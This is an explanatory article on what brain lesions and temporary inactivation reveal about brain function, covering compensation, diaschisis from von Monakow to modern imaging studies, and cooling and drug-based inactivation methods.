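# Compensation, diaschisis and acute versus chronic inactivation in the brain

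## What can damage to a brain area tell us about what that area does?

Lesion research is the study of what people and animals can no longer do after losing part of the brain. It is one of the oldest methods in neuroscience, and much of what textbooks teach about the areas behind speech, memory and movement is based on it. A lesion is the permanent destruction of brain tissue by disease, injury or experiment. Experimenters can also use inactivation, which temporarily silences an area with cold, drugs or light. With both methods, researchers compare behaviour with and without the area and infer its function from the difference.

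To find out whether a behaviour depends on a brain area, researchers have to interfere with that area. Recording from an intact brain is not enough, because an area may be active during a task that would go just as well without it. For example, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that recordings implicate auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sound, in nearly every hearing behaviour, while the results of silencing it vary greatly from study to study.

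When one brain area is damaged or silenced, the rest of the brain changes too. Distant neurons lose their usual input, surviving circuits adjust, and the patient or animal learns to cope with the deficit. Compensation is any change in the rest of the system that reduces the deficit caused by a loss. Findings therefore depend partly on when researchers take their measurements. Acute measurements are made during silencing or within hours to days of a lesion, and chronic measurements are made weeks to years after one. Studies differ in how they classify the days in between.

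### From a loss to a function

One of the simplest cases is the patient H.M., who could form almost no lasting new memories after surgeons treating his epilepsy removed the inner part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. The psychologist Brenda Milner and her colleagues studied him for years. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) uses his case to illustrate the standard inference that, because the damage impaired his memory, the hippocampus must play a crucial role in acquiring new memories in an intact brain. More generally, if behaviour B fails without area A, the inference is that A does B.

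Brain damage can provide evidence about what an area causes, but in patients, researchers don't control the damage or the brain's condition beforehand. H.M. had years of seizures before his operation, and other patients may have had small, unnoticed strokes before the large one that brought them to hospital. Part of a patient's deficit may therefore predate the lesion being studied.

A memory test also requires hearing, attention and speech, so a patient can fail it because any one of these is impaired. The usual safeguard is a dissociation, which *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, defines as damage that impairs one function and spares another. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. For example, damage to one area impairs memory and spears speech, while damage to a different area does the reverse. This pattern rules out explanations such as the patient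 being generally unwell or the memory test being harder. It doesn't show whether the area performs the function itself or only keeps something else able to perform it.

Removing one brain area can abolish a behaviour that another area produces. Suppose area C contains the whole circuit for some behaviour, and area A sends C steady excitation that carries no information. Without A, many neurons in C no longer receive enough input to fire, so the behaviour disappears even though its circuit is intact. An observer who knows only that A is gone will conclude that A produces the behaviour. When experimenters silence one area and thereby disturb the separate function of another, the disturbance is an off-target effect. When damage is the cause and the change appears in intact regions connected to the damaged one, neurologists call it diaschisis. Much experimental work assumes that a change in behaviour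 reflects the function of the manipulated circuit, but Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) show in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that it may not.

Neurologists were already arguing in the 1870s about whether losing a function after brain damage shows where that function resides. In the early 1860s the French surgeon Paul Broca had linked the loss of speech to damage in one region of the left frontal lobe, and by the 1870s the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot was the leading defender of localisation, the view that particular functions reside in particular places. Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard opposed him at the Société de Biologie in Paris. According to Koehler in *Brown-Séquard Syndrome and Networks*, Brown-Séquard proposed in 1875 that the cells serving any one function are scattered through the whole brain in a network, and that irritation at one point can excite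 or inhibit cells far away. Lokhorst (1990), in *Koehler on Brown-Séquard*, explains that on this view, losing speech after damage to Broca's region need not mean that speech resides there, since the damaged tissue might be overstimulating other regions that suppress speech. Brown-Séquard overreached, and Koehler concedes that some of his observations were imprecise. His listeners responded with condescension or, at best, polite indifference, according to Carrera and Tononi (2014) in *Diaschisis*. But Charcot came closer to Brown-Séquard on a practical point in the 1880s, when he warned clinicians against grouping fresh lesions with old ones because fresh ones nearly always cause disturbances nearby or at a distance.

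Strokes follow blood vessels, not functional borders, so a single stroke usually destroys several areas at once. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, distinguish the critical part of a lesion, which causes the symptom, from incidental parts that tend to die along with it. In any one patient the two look the same. Researchers try to separate them with lesion-symptom mapping, which statistically compares where patients are damaged with what they can no longer do. But if one artery feeds both parts, damage to the incidental part will correlate with the symptom even across hundreds of patients. Experimental lesions are more precise, but Slonina and colleagues note that they can also damage the local blood supply and fibres of passage, the nerve fibres that only run through an area on their way elsewhere. Some toxins kill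 cells and spare those fibres, which is one reason experimenters use them.

The word "necessary" can also cause confusion. Suppose fluent speech needs both area X and area Y. Both areas are then necessary for fluent speech, but neither lesion is necessary for disrupted speech, because damage to either area is enough to cause it. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* makes a related point that if a lesion of X impairs a process, the lesion is sufficient for the impairment, but something else might also be able to cause it. Among patients who have lost their speech, some will have X intact and others will have Y intact, so a statistical method that examines one spot of the brain at a time may miss both areas.

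Seghier and Price would rather drop the all-or-nothing language. They suggest that a lesion L counts as a cause of a symptom S when it raises the probability of the symptom:

p(S | L) > p(S | ∼L)

On a probabilistic account, a lesion causes a symptom if the symptom is more probable with the lesion than without it. Different parts of a lesion can be stronger or weaker causes, depending on how much each one raises that probability. This claim is modest but useful, particularly to doctors predicting how a patient will do, though it doesn't show what the area contributed before the damage.

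### When the behaviour survives

Conversely, when an animal loses area A and still performs behaviour B, experimenters may wrongly conclude that A had nothing to do with B.

If the behaviour survives the damage, what remains of the brain is adequate to produce it. The neurobiologist Paul Grobstein thought that lesions could show only that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour, never that it is necessary. Seghier and Price think he was right wherever the link between damage and symptom varies with time, context or the individual. They allow exceptions where the link is stable, and small lesions of the brainstem or of the corticospinal tract, the main motor pathway from cortex to spinal cord, can leave lasting impairments.

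If a behaviour persists after damage, however, the rest of the brain may be able to produce it now without having been responsible for it before. Another area may have taken over. The brain may also have had several ways of producing the behaviour from the start, including ways that use quite different structures (which biologists call degeneracy), and lost only one of them. Or the lesion may have missed part of the target area. Slonina and colleagues note that a spared portion can be enough to sustain some aspects of a behaviour, which makes the area look less important than it is.

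Sometimes a lesion has little effect because the animal can pass the test without using the ability it is meant to measure. For example, to find out whether an animal can hear the direction of a frequency sweep (a tone that glides up or down), an experimenter will train it to tell rising sweeps from falling ones. If both kinds cover exactly the same range of frequencies, the animal has to follow the change over time, and damage to auditory cortex impairs its performance severely. If the ranges overlap only in part, the animal can rely on the pitch at the start or end, and the same damage impairs its performance only mildly.

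The effects of damage also depend on the species. In their review, Slonina and colleagues report that rodents can still locate sounds after losing auditory cortex, while carnivores and primates become profoundly impaired. One suggestion is that animals with sharper hearing depend more on the cortex for it. Whatever the reason, if a rat keeps a behaviour after brain damage, that is weak evidence that a cat would keep it after the same damage, and even weaker evidence that a person would.

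### The course of a deficit

A stroke can suddenly impair a patient's speech. Speech then often improves fairly quickly over the first days and weeks and more slowly after that, though it may not return to its old level. Recovery varies a great deal from person to person, and different processes dominate at different stages.

In the first minutes after an area is damaged or silenced, the brain has had little time to reorganise, so the deficit reflects little compensation. Animal experiments give the best view of this stage. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* (2021) points out that researchers who inject a silencing drug into a monkey's brain can measure the effects in distant regions within minutes. The early deficit still combines the loss of the area itself with the disruption of the regions that relied on its input, and behaviour alone does not show how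 much each contributes.

In the hours and days after a stroke, the brain swells, the swelling presses on healthy tissue, and blood flow changes. Around the dead core there may be a penumbra, tissue that gets too little blood to work but has not yet died and may recover. These changes can cause deficits unrelated to the function of the destroyed area, and they can clear up without any other area taking on new work. Carrera and Tononi suspect that neurologists in the decades after 1914 blamed diaschisis for symptoms that came from swelling or from the penumbra, which nobody yet knew about.

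Diaschisis proper also tends to fade within hours or days, according to *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis* (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004). One likely reason is homeostatic regulation, in which neurons slowly return to their usual level of activity without any need for practice. For example, a neuron that has lost part of its input can become easier to excite until it fires at about its old rate. Otchy and colleagues followed this kind of recovery in songbirds. After they destroyed one area, spontaneous activity in the area downstream collapsed and then returned with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, meaning that roughly 63% of the lost activity was back by then.

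Many lesion experiments miss this stage. Surgery suppresses a finch's singing for a day or two, and its song may have recovered by the time the bird sings again. A researcher who starts testing then will see no deficit and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lesion never caused one.

Experience matters more in the weeks after damage than in the first days. Slonina and colleagues mention animals that relearn a discrimination they had forgotten, switch to different cues, or recruit other circuits to solve the same problem. In patients, age, motivation and the amount of therapy affect the outcome. A test score may return to normal even though the animal or patient now does the task in a completely different way, and a test that records only success or failure will not detect the change.

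Even months or years after the damage, when the acute effects have settled, the remaining deficit may not accurately reflect what the area did. Seghier and Price cite growing evidence that reorganisation and recovery continue even years after a stroke, so the deficit may still be shrinking. Damage can also spread. After a lesion of primary auditory cortex, cells degenerate in the part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, that supplies it with signals. This happens so reliably that experimenters take it as a sign that the lesion succeeded. A chronic deficit may then reflect the loss of this part of the thalamus as well as the original lesion.

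The recovery curve alone does not show which process produced it. The American physiologist John Call Dalton faced this problem in 1861, when he damaged the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, in pigeons. The birds were severely clumsy at first and then recovered very well. Finger and colleagues describe the two explanations he considered, both of which predict this pattern. The remaining parts of the cerebellum might have taken over the work of the missing parts, or the injury might have temporarily depressed the remaining parts, which later resumed their own work.

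Seghier and Price give a hypothetical example of how this affects what we can infer from patients. Three people have similar damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's region. At the first test, two of them have trouble producing speech. At a later test, only one does. We would conclude that the region is important for speech in most people if we saw only the early results, but in a minority if we saw only the later ones. Seghier and Price ask whether a region can still be called "necessary" if the symptom lasts only until surviving circuits adapt. They settle for "critical", meaning that damage there affects processing and might produce symptoms at some point. This weaker claim is sensible, but it leaves much of the original question unanswered.

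Temporarily inactivating an area lets an experimenter test the animal before much compensation has had time to develop, but the results can conflict with those from lesions, which makes the area's role harder to determine. When Otchy and colleagues used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in rats that had learned a precise lever-pressing skill, the rats could no longer perform it properly. Yet rats with larger permanent lesions of the same area could still perform the skill at their first test, five to ten days after surgery. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes two possible explanations for such recoveries: either the area was never directly involved, or another area made up for its loss. Whether an area appears essential can therefore depend on how it is disabled and how long afterwards the animal is tested.

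## Why do undamaged regions work less well after damage elsewhere?

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the word diaschisis in 1902, from Greek words for "across" and "to split", to describe the reduced function of intact brain regions that have lost input from a damaged one. He gave his fullest account of it in a 1914 book.

### Von Monakow's definition

Carrera and Tononi divide von Monakow's 1914 definition of diaschisis into four parts. First, there is a lesion in one area of the brain. Second, a distant region loses its excitability, which von Monakow called a "functional standstill". Third, this happens because the lesion has interrupted the connections between the two. Fourth, the effect is temporary, and the patient improves as it wears off.

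According to Finger and colleagues, von Monakow did not accept Brown-Séquard's proposal that damaged tissue irritates or inhibits distant regions, and he doubted that inhibitory synapses existed at all. He also distinguished diaschisis from swelling and disturbed circulation, which can upset a patient's breathing, pulse and consciousness. Diaschisis instead affects a specific function, such as the voluntary movement of one leg, though he accepted that poor circulation could make it much worse.

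Von Monakow wanted to explain symptoms that the location of the damage did not account for. For example, most right-handed people depend on the left hemisphere for speech, yet sudden damage to the right hemisphere sometimes impairs their speech for a while. He proposed that the damage temporarily depressed the matching area on the left. The corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, connects the two hemispheres, so the left side could lose input without being injured itself.

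Von Monakow also used diaschisis to explain recovery. He thought the depressed region resumes its own function, an explanation Dalton had already considered for his pigeons. Many of von Monakow's contemporaries believed in vicariation, in which an area takes over a lost function that it did not perform before. Von Monakow could not see how an area could do this without severely impairing its original function. He didn't rule out vicariation for recovery long after the damage, but he thought the fading of diaschisis was usually the simpler explanation.

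He concluded that finding the damage behind a symptom is different from finding where a function resides. He thought researchers should at least wait until diaschisis has worn off before inferring an area's role. Even then, he warned, distant areas would still lack some of their connections, which might contribute to any remaining deficit.

Von Monakow later added a form of diaschisis that never fades, *diaschisis protractiva*. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber thought this spoiled the theory's elegance. It also made the theory harder to test. Fading was the main sign by which a doctor could tell diaschisis from the direct effect of losing tissue, and now a permanent deficit could be due to either. Von Monakow could not measure activity in a living patient's brain, so he could not check which regions were depressed.

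### From the cortex to the cerebellum

In the 1970s, positron emission tomography (PET) allowed researchers to measure blood flow and metabolism throughout the brain using radioactive tracers. In 1981 Jean-Claude Baron and his colleagues used PET to describe crossed cerebellar diaschisis, in which damage to one cerebral hemisphere lowers activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum. It is still the best-studied example of diaschisis.

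Neurons in the cortex excite neurons in the pons, a part of the brainstem. These neurons excite the cerebellum through fibres that cross the midline, so the left cortex mainly drives the right half of the cerebellum. A stroke on the left can kill the cortical neurons in this pathway or cut their fibres. The neurons in the pons then receive less excitation and fire less, and so do the cells they drive in the right cerebellum. Less active cells use less glucose and oxygen. Because blood vessels adjust their flow to local demand, blood flow in the right cerebellum falls too.

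The artery blocked in the stroke does not supply the opposite half of the cerebellum, so the blockage cannot directly explain the reduced blood flow there. Crossed cerebellar diaschisis is therefore a clearer example of diaschisis than a depressed region right next to the stroke, which the blocked artery may also supply.

Blood flow is only an indirect measure of neuronal activity, however. Carrera and Tononi describe experiments in rats in which a stroke in the left cortex reduced neuronal firing in the right cortex and the cerebellum considerably more than it reduced blood flow there. A scan that measures only blood flow may therefore underestimate how far the depression extends.

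The cerebellum also sends signals back to the cortex through the thalamus. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Sheng, Jia and Naeije, 2026) suggests that diaschisis is at least partly a failure of this whole loop. In this account, a stroke deprives the cerebellum of input, and the weakened cerebellum then gives less support to parts of the cortex that the stroke did not damage. This is a hypothesis that still needs testing in patients.

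### How many patients have it?

About half of stroke patients show diaschisis on a scan. In *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025) combined 66 studies of 3,021 patients whose strokes came from a blocked blood vessel. They counted a patient as having diaschisis if blood flow, metabolism or activity was low in an intact region that was distant from the damage but connected to it. The pooled prevalence was 53% (95% confidence interval 47% to 58%). Most of the studies covered only the cerebellum, where prevalence was 49%. In the eight studies of the thalamus on the same side as the stroke, it was 52%.

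The estimates vary a great deal with the type of scan:

| Method | What it measures | Studies | Patients | Pooled prevalence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial spin labelling MRI | Blood flow, using magnetically labelled blood | 4 | 181 | 67% (48–86%) |
| PET | Blood flow or metabolism, using a radioactive tracer | 14 | 297 | 58% (46–70%) |
| SPECT | Blood flow, using a radioactive tracer | 30 | 959 | 53% (45–60%) |
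| CT perfusion | Passage of blood, using X-rays | 10 | 1,066 | 49% (40–59%) |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen | 3 | 66 | 42% (31–52%) |
| Contrast perfusion MRI | Passage of an injected contrast agent | 3 | 414 | 28% (9–48%) |

Two older studies with another CT technique covered only 38 patients, and their estimate is too unstable to use.

Jia and colleagues plausibly attribute much of this variation to what each method can detect, but the methods were also used on different patients. The three studies behind the lowest figure all scanned people within a week of the stroke, and none reported a blockage of a large artery. Studies also used different cutoffs for low blood flow. The 53% is best read as an average over many ways of measuring, not as any particular patient's risk.

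Patients' age made little difference, and stroke severity only a modest one. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that the connections a stroke cuts matter more than who the patient is. But many of the studies left out basic clinical details, including how severe the strokes were, so the comparison is weak.

### Kinds of remote change

Researchers used most of these scans to look for low activity in a region while the patient rested. Carrera and Tononi call this low activity diaschisis at rest and distinguish it from three other types of diaschisis.

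In functional diaschisis, an undamaged region responds abnormally during a task. One patient with damage deep in the left hemisphere had normal activity in the right cerebellum at rest, but too little when moving the right hand. The effect can also depend on the task. In four patients with damage to Broca's region, an intact area in the temporal lobe responded too weakly during reading. In one of them, the same area became active during a task about the meaning of words, so it could evidently still work when its input came from somewhere other than the damaged region.

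Connectional diaschisis is a change in the relationship between two intact regions. Researchers often measure it as functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together. Connectomal diaschisis is a change in the organisation of the brain's whole network of connections, or connectome. When Carrera and Tononi proposed this type in 2014, most of the evidence for it came from computer models in which researchers deleted parts of the network.

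Von Monakow counted only losses of activity as diaschisis, but Carrera and Tononi also count increases, which can occur when the damaged region had been inhibiting another. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, for instance, the left motor cortex may become unusually active when the patient moves the weakened left hand. The healthy hemisphere could be compensating for the damage, but Carrera and Tononi lean towards diaschisis because the extra activity appears early and tends to fade as the hand recovers. However, a recovering hand would also need less compensation, so the fading alone doesn't favour either explanation.

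Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons. To study individual neurons, Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, used two monkeys that had learned to pick food pellets out of a narrow slot with the thumb and index finger. In 13 experiments, they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the hand area of the left motor cortex. They describe this as a model of brain injury, but the inactivation was temporary. They recorded from the ventral premotor cortex, a nearby area involved in grasping, in both hemispheres. They recorded continuously from before the injection until after the monkeys resumed the task about half an hour later, so they could compare the same neurons before and after. They followed 94 neurons on the left and 138 on the right, counting some more than once.

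The monkeys' right hands became slow and clumsy within half an hour of the injection. In both hemispheres, some premotor neurons fired more and others less, and the pattern differed between phases of the grasp, so the effect was more complicated than a general loss of activity. The results may underestimate how many neurons fell silent, since the researchers left out any neuron that disappeared from the recording after the injection, and some of those may have stopped firing.

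The firing also changed when the monkeys used the left hand, which moved at its normal speed and with normal muscle activity. So the changes were not simply a by-product of clumsier movement. The result also shows that neurons far from a silenced area can fire quite differently without any measurable effect on what the animal does.

Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, looked for effects of a lesion on distant brain regions in a man known as SM. A car accident at age 18 left him with a lesion of about one cubic centimetre in the visual part of his right temporal lobe. The lesion caused visual agnosia, so he can see edges and colours but has great difficulty recognising objects. His deficit is so severe that damage on both sides of the brain at first seemed likely. He named 61% of ordinary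 pictures of objects, compared with 97% for healthy people. When the researchers cut the pictures into four squares and rearranged them, he named 9%, compared with roughly 80% for healthy people.

The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while SM and five healthy people viewed pictures scrambled to different degrees. In healthy visual cortex, the response grows as the object becomes easier to recognise. They measured the slope of this increase separately for slow and fast brain rhythms. At the site of SM's lesion, the slope was lower than normal in nearly all rhythms. At the matching site in his intact left hemisphere, it was lower only in the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second). Theta rhythms may help to coordinate distant regions, so the researchers suggest that the lesion disrupted communication between the hemispheres.

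SM's left hemisphere seems to respond abnormally. An earlier brain-scanning study had found reduced activity at the same left-hemisphere site when he had to tell objects apart, though not when he simply looked at them. The special role of theta is less certain, because the faster beta band was also affected in larger visual areas on the left, and the whole comparison rests on one patient and five controls. Cause and effect are also unclear. SM says he works out what an object is by piecing together its features, and this unusual way of looking could itself produce unusual activity on both sides of his brain. The researchers have filed a patent on their method, and three of them have interests in a company that intends to license it.

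### Does diaschisis always fade?

SM was 47 at the time of the EEG study, so his left hemisphere was still responding abnormally almost 30 years after the injury. A disturbance that wears off within hours or days can't easily explain this.

The prevalence figures don't show much fading either. In the SPECT studies that Jia and colleagues combined, 50% of patients had diaschisis in the first seven days after the stroke and 58% had it later. In the PET studies, the figures were 46% and 53%. However, the early and late figures come from different groups of patients. Only six of the 66 studies scanned the same patients repeatedly, and Jia and colleagues did not pool them because follow-up times ranged from three days to five years. We therefore know roughly how common diaschisis is but very little about how long it lasts in any one person.

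The clearest evidence for a lasting effect comes from children who have had a hemispherotomy. In this operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a diseased part of the cortex from the rest of the brain so that seizures can't spread, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro et al., 2025) compared EEG recordings from ten children before and after the operation. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. All were awake during both recordings, and the second was made 7 to 35 months after surgery.

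Large, slow waves of under two cycles per second had appeared over the disconnected cortex. Waves like these are typical of deep sleep. To measure the overall shift towards slow activity, the researchers calculated how steeply the power P of the EEG signal falls as the frequency f rises:

log P(f) ≈ c + β log f

Here c is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is the slope of the line. A more negative β means that slow rhythms make up a larger share of the signal. After surgery, β became more negative over the disconnected cortex in all ten children. Its average there fell between the values for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep in 44 children without neurological abnormalities, while activity in the other hemisphere still resembled wakefulness.

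The other hemisphere had also lost its connections across the midline but had kept its input from the thalamus, the brainstem and other structures below the cortex. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that the loss of this input is the main cause of the slow waves. The waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates. These findings fit a cortex cut off from the thalamus.

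These results show that intact connections can be essential for normal activity and that time alone does not always make up for losing them. They don't show that ordinary diaschisis is permanent. The disconnected cortex had lost almost all of its input, whereas a stroke usually leaves distant regions with some of theirs. Homeostatic regulation can then bring those regions' activity back up, as it did in Otchy and colleagues' songbirds. How far a region recovers probably depends on how much input it has left, but nobody has yet tested this across patients with different degrees of disconnection.

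The operation is also an imperfect model of diaschisis. The disconnected cortex was already abnormal, because of a malformation or an injury around birth, and its activity was slightly slow even before surgery. Each child had only one recording after surgery, so we can't tell whether the slow waves were getting weaker. The disconnected cortex can also no longer control the body, so we can't use behaviour to judge how the slow waves affect its function.

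### Does it cause symptoms?

The main objection to giving diaschisis a large role in explaining deficits is that a region can be less active on a scan without the patient being any worse off. The best-known example, crossed cerebellar diaschisis, supports this objection. In 2014 Carrera and Tononi reported that nobody had found a definite clinical effect of it in humans, other primates or rodents. Their definition of diaschisis requires that a remote change correlate with behaviour and tend to return to normal, so read strictly, it might exclude crossed cerebellar diaschisis.

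Metabolism can also fall at the wrong time to explain a patient's symptoms. In some patients with damage to the cortex, metabolism in the opposite hemisphere did not fall until days or weeks after the stroke, when the patients were getting better. If this decline had been causing their symptoms, the patients should have been getting worse. Carrera and Tononi suggest that it may have reflected the slow degeneration of nerve cells.

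More recent work gives more support to a role for the cerebellum. Sheng and colleagues cite evidence that patients whose crossed cerebellar diaschisis persists have poorer outcomes. But more harmful strokes may also cause more diaschisis, which would produce this correlation even if the cerebellar change were harmless. Sheng and colleagues say that the extent of diaschisis depends more on how much of the brain has poor blood flow than on the size of the dead core. The correlation could still have the same explanation, because poor blood flow can itself cause symptoms. Five months earlier, the same three neurologists had written in their meta-analysis that the clinical relevance of diaschisis remained to be established.

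Lower activity in an intact cerebellum could plausibly affect movement. Sheng and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Fields and colleagues of ageing mice, whose coordination declined as neurons in the cerebellum called Purkinje cells fired less. Few of these neurons had died, and the mice moved better when the researchers restored the firing. The mice were ageing normally and had not had strokes, so the study shows only that reduced firing can impair movement without much cell loss.

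The case for diaschisis is stronger when a stroke damages structures below the cortex. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient who developed severe amnesia after a small stroke in the left thalamus. PET showed low metabolism in the posterior cingulate cortex, an intact area that receives signals from the damaged part of the thalamus. Other patients, with strokes in both the left and right thalamus, became apathetic and lost almost all spontaneity. Blood flow was low in the middle of their frontal lobes, and direct damage there causes nearly identical symptoms.

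The thalamus and cortex work together, so damage to either could produce these symptoms whether or not the other becomes less active. The thalamic damage therefore need not have caused them by shutting down the cortex. Most of the evidence comes from single cases and small series. It is also unclear why cortical diaschisis should matter after thalamic strokes but rarely after cortical ones. Carrera and Tononi tentatively suggest that some parts of the thalamus send fibres widely through the layers of the cortex, so losing them disturbs local circuits more than losing the narrower connections between cortical areas.

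Changes in connectivity track symptoms better than low activity does. In a 2007 study that Carrera and Tononi describe, He and colleagues scanned 11 patients with attention problems after strokes in the right hemisphere. Activity in the left and right parietal lobes, which help to direct attention, normally rises and falls together. Soon after the stroke, this coordination had broken down, and the breakdown correlated with the patients' difficulty paying attention. The coordination later returned completely to normal.

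Studies of movement have similarly found that after strokes below the cortex, the left and right motor areas become less coordinated with each other. The change is greatest early on, correlates with the patient's impairment and diminishes as movement returns. Von Monakow's theory predicts this course, which appears even where the activity of the individual areas doesn't follow the same pattern. Sheng and colleagues, citing Siegel and colleagues (2016) among others, add that connectivity predicts deficits in several kinds of behaviour beyond what the location of the lesion can explain.

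Prediction is useful to doctors, but it doesn't show whether altered connectivity causes the deficits. Patients who recover use their brains differently from patients who don't, so better behaviour could help restore connectivity, just as restored connectivity could improve behaviour. Functional MRI is also less reliable after a stroke because it detects changes in blood oxygen, which damaged or narrowed vessels can delay. Two regions may then appear out of step even when their neurons are not.

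A more direct test is to change the activity of the remote region and see whether the patient improves. Researchers have tried this with magnetic pulses and weak electric currents applied through the scalp. If an overactive motor cortex on the healthy side is holding back the damaged side, quietening it should help the weakened hand. According to Carrera and Tononi, the trials up to 2014 gave conflicting results and showed no clear benefit, although they used different doses and treated patients at different stages of recovery.

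## How can a brain area be switched off and on again?

Researchers usually have to change brain activity in patients from outside the skull, but in animals they can silence one area directly for minutes or hours and then let it recover. The two classic methods are chilling the area and injecting a drug into it.

### Cooling

Physiologists first used cold to block brain activity at the start of the twentieth century. A common device today is the cryoloop, a small loop of steel tubing that surgeons shape to the brain's surface or slide into one of its folds. Orton, Poon and Rees (2012), in *Deactivation of the inferior colliculus by cooling demonstrates intercollicular modulation*, used one in guinea pigs. They pumped ethanol chilled to −80°C through the loop and, guided by a temperature sensor at its tip, adjusted the pump to hold the loop near 5°C. They never let it drop below 2°C, because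 greater cold could injure the tissue. When the pump stops, blood rewarms the area and the neurons recover within minutes.

A sensor on a cooling loop measures the temperature of the loop, but the brain beneath it is warmer. Cooke, Goldring and colleagues (2012), in *Fabrication of an inexpensive, implantable cooling device for reversible brain deactivation*, therefore put a sensor in the cortex. Their device is a coil of silicone tubing set in a soft polymer, and a computer adjusts the pump according to the temperature of the brain. The device can cool a patch of cortex from 37°C to 20°C in under three minutes and then hold it within 0.3°C of the target.

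Most experimenters aim to cool the brain area to 20°C or lower. Cooke and colleagues found that neurons in rats, ferrets and monkeys stopped responding to touch at or below that temperature. According to *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance*, responses return to normal above 24°C.

Experiments on brain slices suggest that 20°C may not be cold enough to stop neurons firing. In *Synaptic transmission in the neocortex during reversible cooling*, Volgushev, Vidyasagar and colleagues (2000) recorded from 32 neurons in slices of rat visual cortex at 7 to 35°C, while applying electric shocks to the fibres that carried input to them. Below about 20°C, the responses shrank in every neuron. But strong shocks could still make some neurons fire at 9°C, and firing stopped completely only well below 10°C.

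Mild cooling made the neurons easier to excite. A resting neuron stays quiet partly because potassium ions leak out of it, which keeps the inside of the cell electrically negative. Cold reduces this leak, so each degree of cooling moves the cell's voltage about 1.3 millivolts closer to the level at which it fires. The shock needed to make the neurons fire was weakest at around 20°C, a temperature at which many laboratories treat cortex as silent. Much more cooling shifts the voltage so far that the channels that start a nerve impulse can no longer reset, and the neuron stops firing.

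The shocks may explain part of the disagreement. A shock activates many fibres at the same instant, whereas a touch or a sound produces input that is more scattered in time. Cold also delays each response and makes its timing less regular, so responses to touch or sound could disappear while the neurons can still fire. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Volgushev and colleagues also cite recordings from living animals in which responses to visual stimuli usually disappeared only below 10°C. Cooling to 20°C severely disrupts what an area sends to the rest of the brain, but it may not silence every neuron.

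In the slices, the shocks were 0.5 to 1.5 mm from the recorded neurons, so any response below 10°C means that axons, the neurons' output fibres, were still carrying signals over that distance. This suggests that fibres of passage, which cross an area without ending there, probably keep conducting when the area is cooled to 15°C, though more slowly. They may stop conducting if they are pressed against a loop at 2°C.

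### How far the cold spreads

Tissue gets warmer with distance from the loop. If it warms by g degrees per millimetre and the loop is at temperature T, the tissue reaches 20°C at a distance of

d = (20 − T) / g

*Callosal Influence on Visual Receptive Fields* describes a loop that measured 5 by 3 mm and was cooled to about 2°C. The tissue warmed by 10 to 15°C per millimetre away from the loop. At 12°C per millimetre, the silenced area extends 1.5 mm (d) beyond the loop on every side, which matches the paper's estimate of about 8 by 6 mm. If neurons fall silent only at 10°C, the same calculation gives about 6.3 by 4.3 mm, a little more than half that area.

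Direct measurements are more reliable than this kind of estimate because the temperature gradient varies between devices. Cooke and colleagues measured only 5.6°C per millimetre under theirs. *Acute Inactivation of Primary Auditory Cortex Causes a Sound Localisation Deficit* reports temperatures around a loop on the auditory cortex of an anaesthetised ferret. The cortex stayed above 20°C more than half a millimetre outside the loop. At the centre of the loop, the tissue was below 20°C to a depth of about 1.75 mm, which includes every layer of the cortex in most places.

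Volgushev and colleagues expect the rim of mildly cooled tissue around the silenced area to be more excitable than normal. Overexcited neurons there may cause off-target effects by sending abnormal signals to other areas. The researchers conclude that cooling is a good way to study how one region affects another, provided the two are far enough apart, but a poor way to study processing inside the cooled region.

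Small differences in where cooling loops sit can greatly change their effect. In the macaque cingulate experiment, the researchers kept the loops at 1 to 3°C in one monkey. The other stopped doing the task at such low temperatures, so they kept its loops at 14 to 15°C. They suspect that the loops touched the second monkey's brain but sat about half a millimetre from the first's, which could have made a difference of 5 to 10°C. That is plausible, but Volgushev and colleagues estimate that a cooling plate at 10°C or above doesn't reliably silence even the tissue next to it, so the second monkey's cortex may have been partly silent and partly overexcited.

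Mild cooling can also make remote effects harder to study. Orton and colleagues cooled one inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, and found that firing changed in the one on the other side. They attribute this mainly to the loss of signals between the two. But in their temperature tests, the uncooled side also became about 4°C colder. The drop was probably smaller during the recordings, when the cortex above it was still in place. If these neurons behave like those in the slices, a drop of even 2°C would bring them between 2 and 3 millivolts closer to firing. Lost input is still more likely to be the main cause, but the cold may have contributed.

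### Drugs

Experimenters usually choose drugs for deep structures and very small targets, which are hard to cool from the surface. The most widely used drug is muscimol, which acts on GABA-A receptors, the receptors through which GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, makes neurons harder to excite. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* explains that muscimol affects cell bodies and their input branches but not fibres that only pass through the area. A related drug, THIP, binds more weakly, which makes it useful for affecting a larger area while causing only a modest deficit.

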